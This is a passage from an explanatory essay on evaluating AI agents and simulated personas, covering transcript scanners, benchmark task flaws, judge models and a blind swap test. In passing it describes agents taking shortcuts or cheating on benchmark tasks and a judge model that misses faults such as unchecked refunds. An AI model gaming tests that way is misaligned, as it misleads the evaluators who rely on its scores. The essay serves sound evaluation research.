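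The scanners also missed many flaws, and most of their flags for broken tools were false alarms. Some percentages are very uncertain. GPT-5.4's 74% for broken tools has a 95% interval of 42% to 100%, because people confirmed only ten such cases. The graders could see the scanners' output, so they may have missed some of the same flaws, which would inflate the measured sensitivity. Mohl and colleagues did little to optimise the scanners and regard the results as a reasonable lower bound on what is possible.

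The transcripts used to develop the scanners contained no conversations with users. When the scanners were run on the customer conversations in *τ²-Bench*, GPT-5.4 mistook the back-and-forth format for leaking information to the agent, while Claude did not. A scanner that works on coding agents therefore needs new validation before it is used in persona research, such as on a simulated town hearing.

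Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many clean transcripts are needed to rule out a common flaw. Suppose 5% of transcripts contain a flaw and a person notices 80% of those. The person then has a 4% chance of finding a flaw in each transcript, and about a 5% chance (0.96⁷⁵) of finding none in 75. With a scanner that catches only half of the flaws, about 120 clean transcripts are needed. The same numbers apply when a researcher wants to show that a model rarely breaks its persona.

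### The case for fixing the criteria first

An analyst who reads enough transcripts and is free enough in choosing the categories will find some pattern. In the airline study, GPT-5 labelled 35 tasks as the benchmark's fault and Claude, using the same rubric, labelled 33, while the researchers settled on 25. An analyst who trusted GPT-5 would have computed the corrected score from 15 tasks. At the bus hearing, an analyst who expects the notice to matter could easily count a remark about dark bus stops as a reference to the early bus, while a sceptic would call it a stock complaint.

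Telling reviewers the outcome makes this worse. CAISI gave its model reviewers each run's score because they had trouble determining whether the agent had succeeded. That is a sensible fix, but a reviewer told that an agent passed may be quicker to label an unusual step as cheating.

A supporter of built-in rubrics can also argue that a problem needs to be discovered only once, because the tasks or scoring can then be changed to account for it. For example, the leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* now lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known problems, and the main results come from the 26 tasks in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The maintainers released corrected tasks in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. CAISI likewise suggests that evaluators add a check to the scoring for any rule that agents often break.

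*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, does this for simulated callers. Its developers defined five kinds of caller error that can spoil a test, such as hanging up too early, withholding information the agent needs, or repeating a request the agent has already fulfilled. A judge checks each conversation for these errors, and the system reruns any that fail. The developers validated the judge partly on real caller failures from earlier runs. The reruns protect the agent's score from caller errors, but the developers also need to report how many there were, or readers can't tell how often the caller failed to follow its instructions.

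This is a strong argument for turning findings into fixed criteria, but it applies only after someone has made those findings. Kirgis and colleagues reply that even careful designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as agents take on longer tasks. The same problem arises with simulated people, since a new model or a small change to the prompt can produce a kind of failure that the old rubric doesn't cover. It makes sense to compare models on fixed criteria and still read a sample of transcripts from each new model.

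### What one brief can't show

Suppose a model writes 1,000 speeches as the same nurse, given the same notice. A rubric passes 90% of them, and coders find that 76% reflect the notice. Even with good criteria and careful coders, neither figure measures responsiveness, because the nurse and the notice never change. The same is true of the scores in UserProxyBench.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how misleading a rate can be when there is nothing to compare it with. He copied correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each copy, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter language model judged the runs from only the customer's request and the final reply.

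The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on which of these four faults they contained. It flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often, because it read identical text in both cases. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check them, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

Coders who say that 76% of the nurse's speeches reflect the notice may be in the same position as Mohammadi's judge. To find out, the researcher has to also show them speeches generated with a different notice, without saying which are which.

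### Which notice did the speaker have?

A swap test supplies the missing comparison and can use both kinds of scoring. Suppose the original notice cancels the 5:07 bus and an otherwise identical copy cancels the 4:07. The nurse finishes work at five, so only the original notice cancels a bus the nurse could have caught.

1. Before the runs, the researcher writes a short rubric: how the nurse votes on restoring the cancelled bus, and which bus she names.
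2. The model writes 50 speeches with each notice, every one in a new conversation.
3. An assistant who doesn't know which notice produced which speech blanks out all bus times, and a program shuffles the speeches.
4. A coder reads both notices and then decides, for each speech, which one the speaker had. The coder also marks the words that settled it.
5. The researcher reveals the answers, and compares the votes and the coder's choices between the two groups.

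The coder can know the persona here, because it is the same in every run. The vote shows whether the notice changed the nurse's decision. Blind matching can also pick up differences that no criterion mentions, and the marked words show what those differences were.

Suppose the coder gets 80 of the 100 right. Guessing would give 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so 80 is six standard deviations above chance. The probability of doing that well by luck is less than one in a billion, so if the blinding worked, the notice affected the speeches.

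The coder could have classified 80 of the 100 speeches correctly by recognising 60 and guessing the other 40, since half of the guesses would be right. The result therefore doesn't show that the notice affected 80 speeches. The 95% interval for the coder's accuracy is about 71% to 87%. Total variation distance limits how often anyone can guess right, so an accuracy of 80% implies a distance of at least 0.60 between the two sets of speeches, or at least 0.42 at the bottom of the interval.

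If 16 of the 20 errors are speeches generated with the altered notice, the coder may be choosing the original notice whenever a speech contains no clue. The researcher should then read those 16 speeches, which may show that the model often ignores a notice that doesn't affect the nurse.

Blanking out the times prevents the coder from succeeding just by reading them. If the coder got 97 right with the times visible but only 55 with them hidden, the notice might have changed little in the speeches beyond the stated time. With 80 right and the times hidden, something else in the speeches must differ. That difference could still be shallow, such as a mention of the middle of the night instead of the early morning, so the marked words are useful for checking it.

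Even then, the result doesn't show that the persona had any effect, because every speaker was the nurse. To test that, the researcher could change the end of her shift to four o'clock and repeat the experiment. She should now be stranded without the 4:07 and have much less reason to mind losing the 5:07. If the complaints move from the notice about the 5:07 to the one about the 4:07, the model is combining the notice with the persona.

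The result also does not show that the nurse reacts as strongly as a real one would, or that her other opinions stayed the same. It covers only one pair of notices. Repeating the test with a reworded copy of the original notice would show whether wording alone has an effect, though wording is unlikely to explain the 80 because the 4:07 and 5:07 notices differ so little.

A score near 50 would be harder to interpret than one of 80, because the test can easily miss a real difference. Even if a coder could tell the speeches apart 60% of the time, a test with 100 transcripts would fail to reach significance at the 5% level in almost four out of ten attempts.
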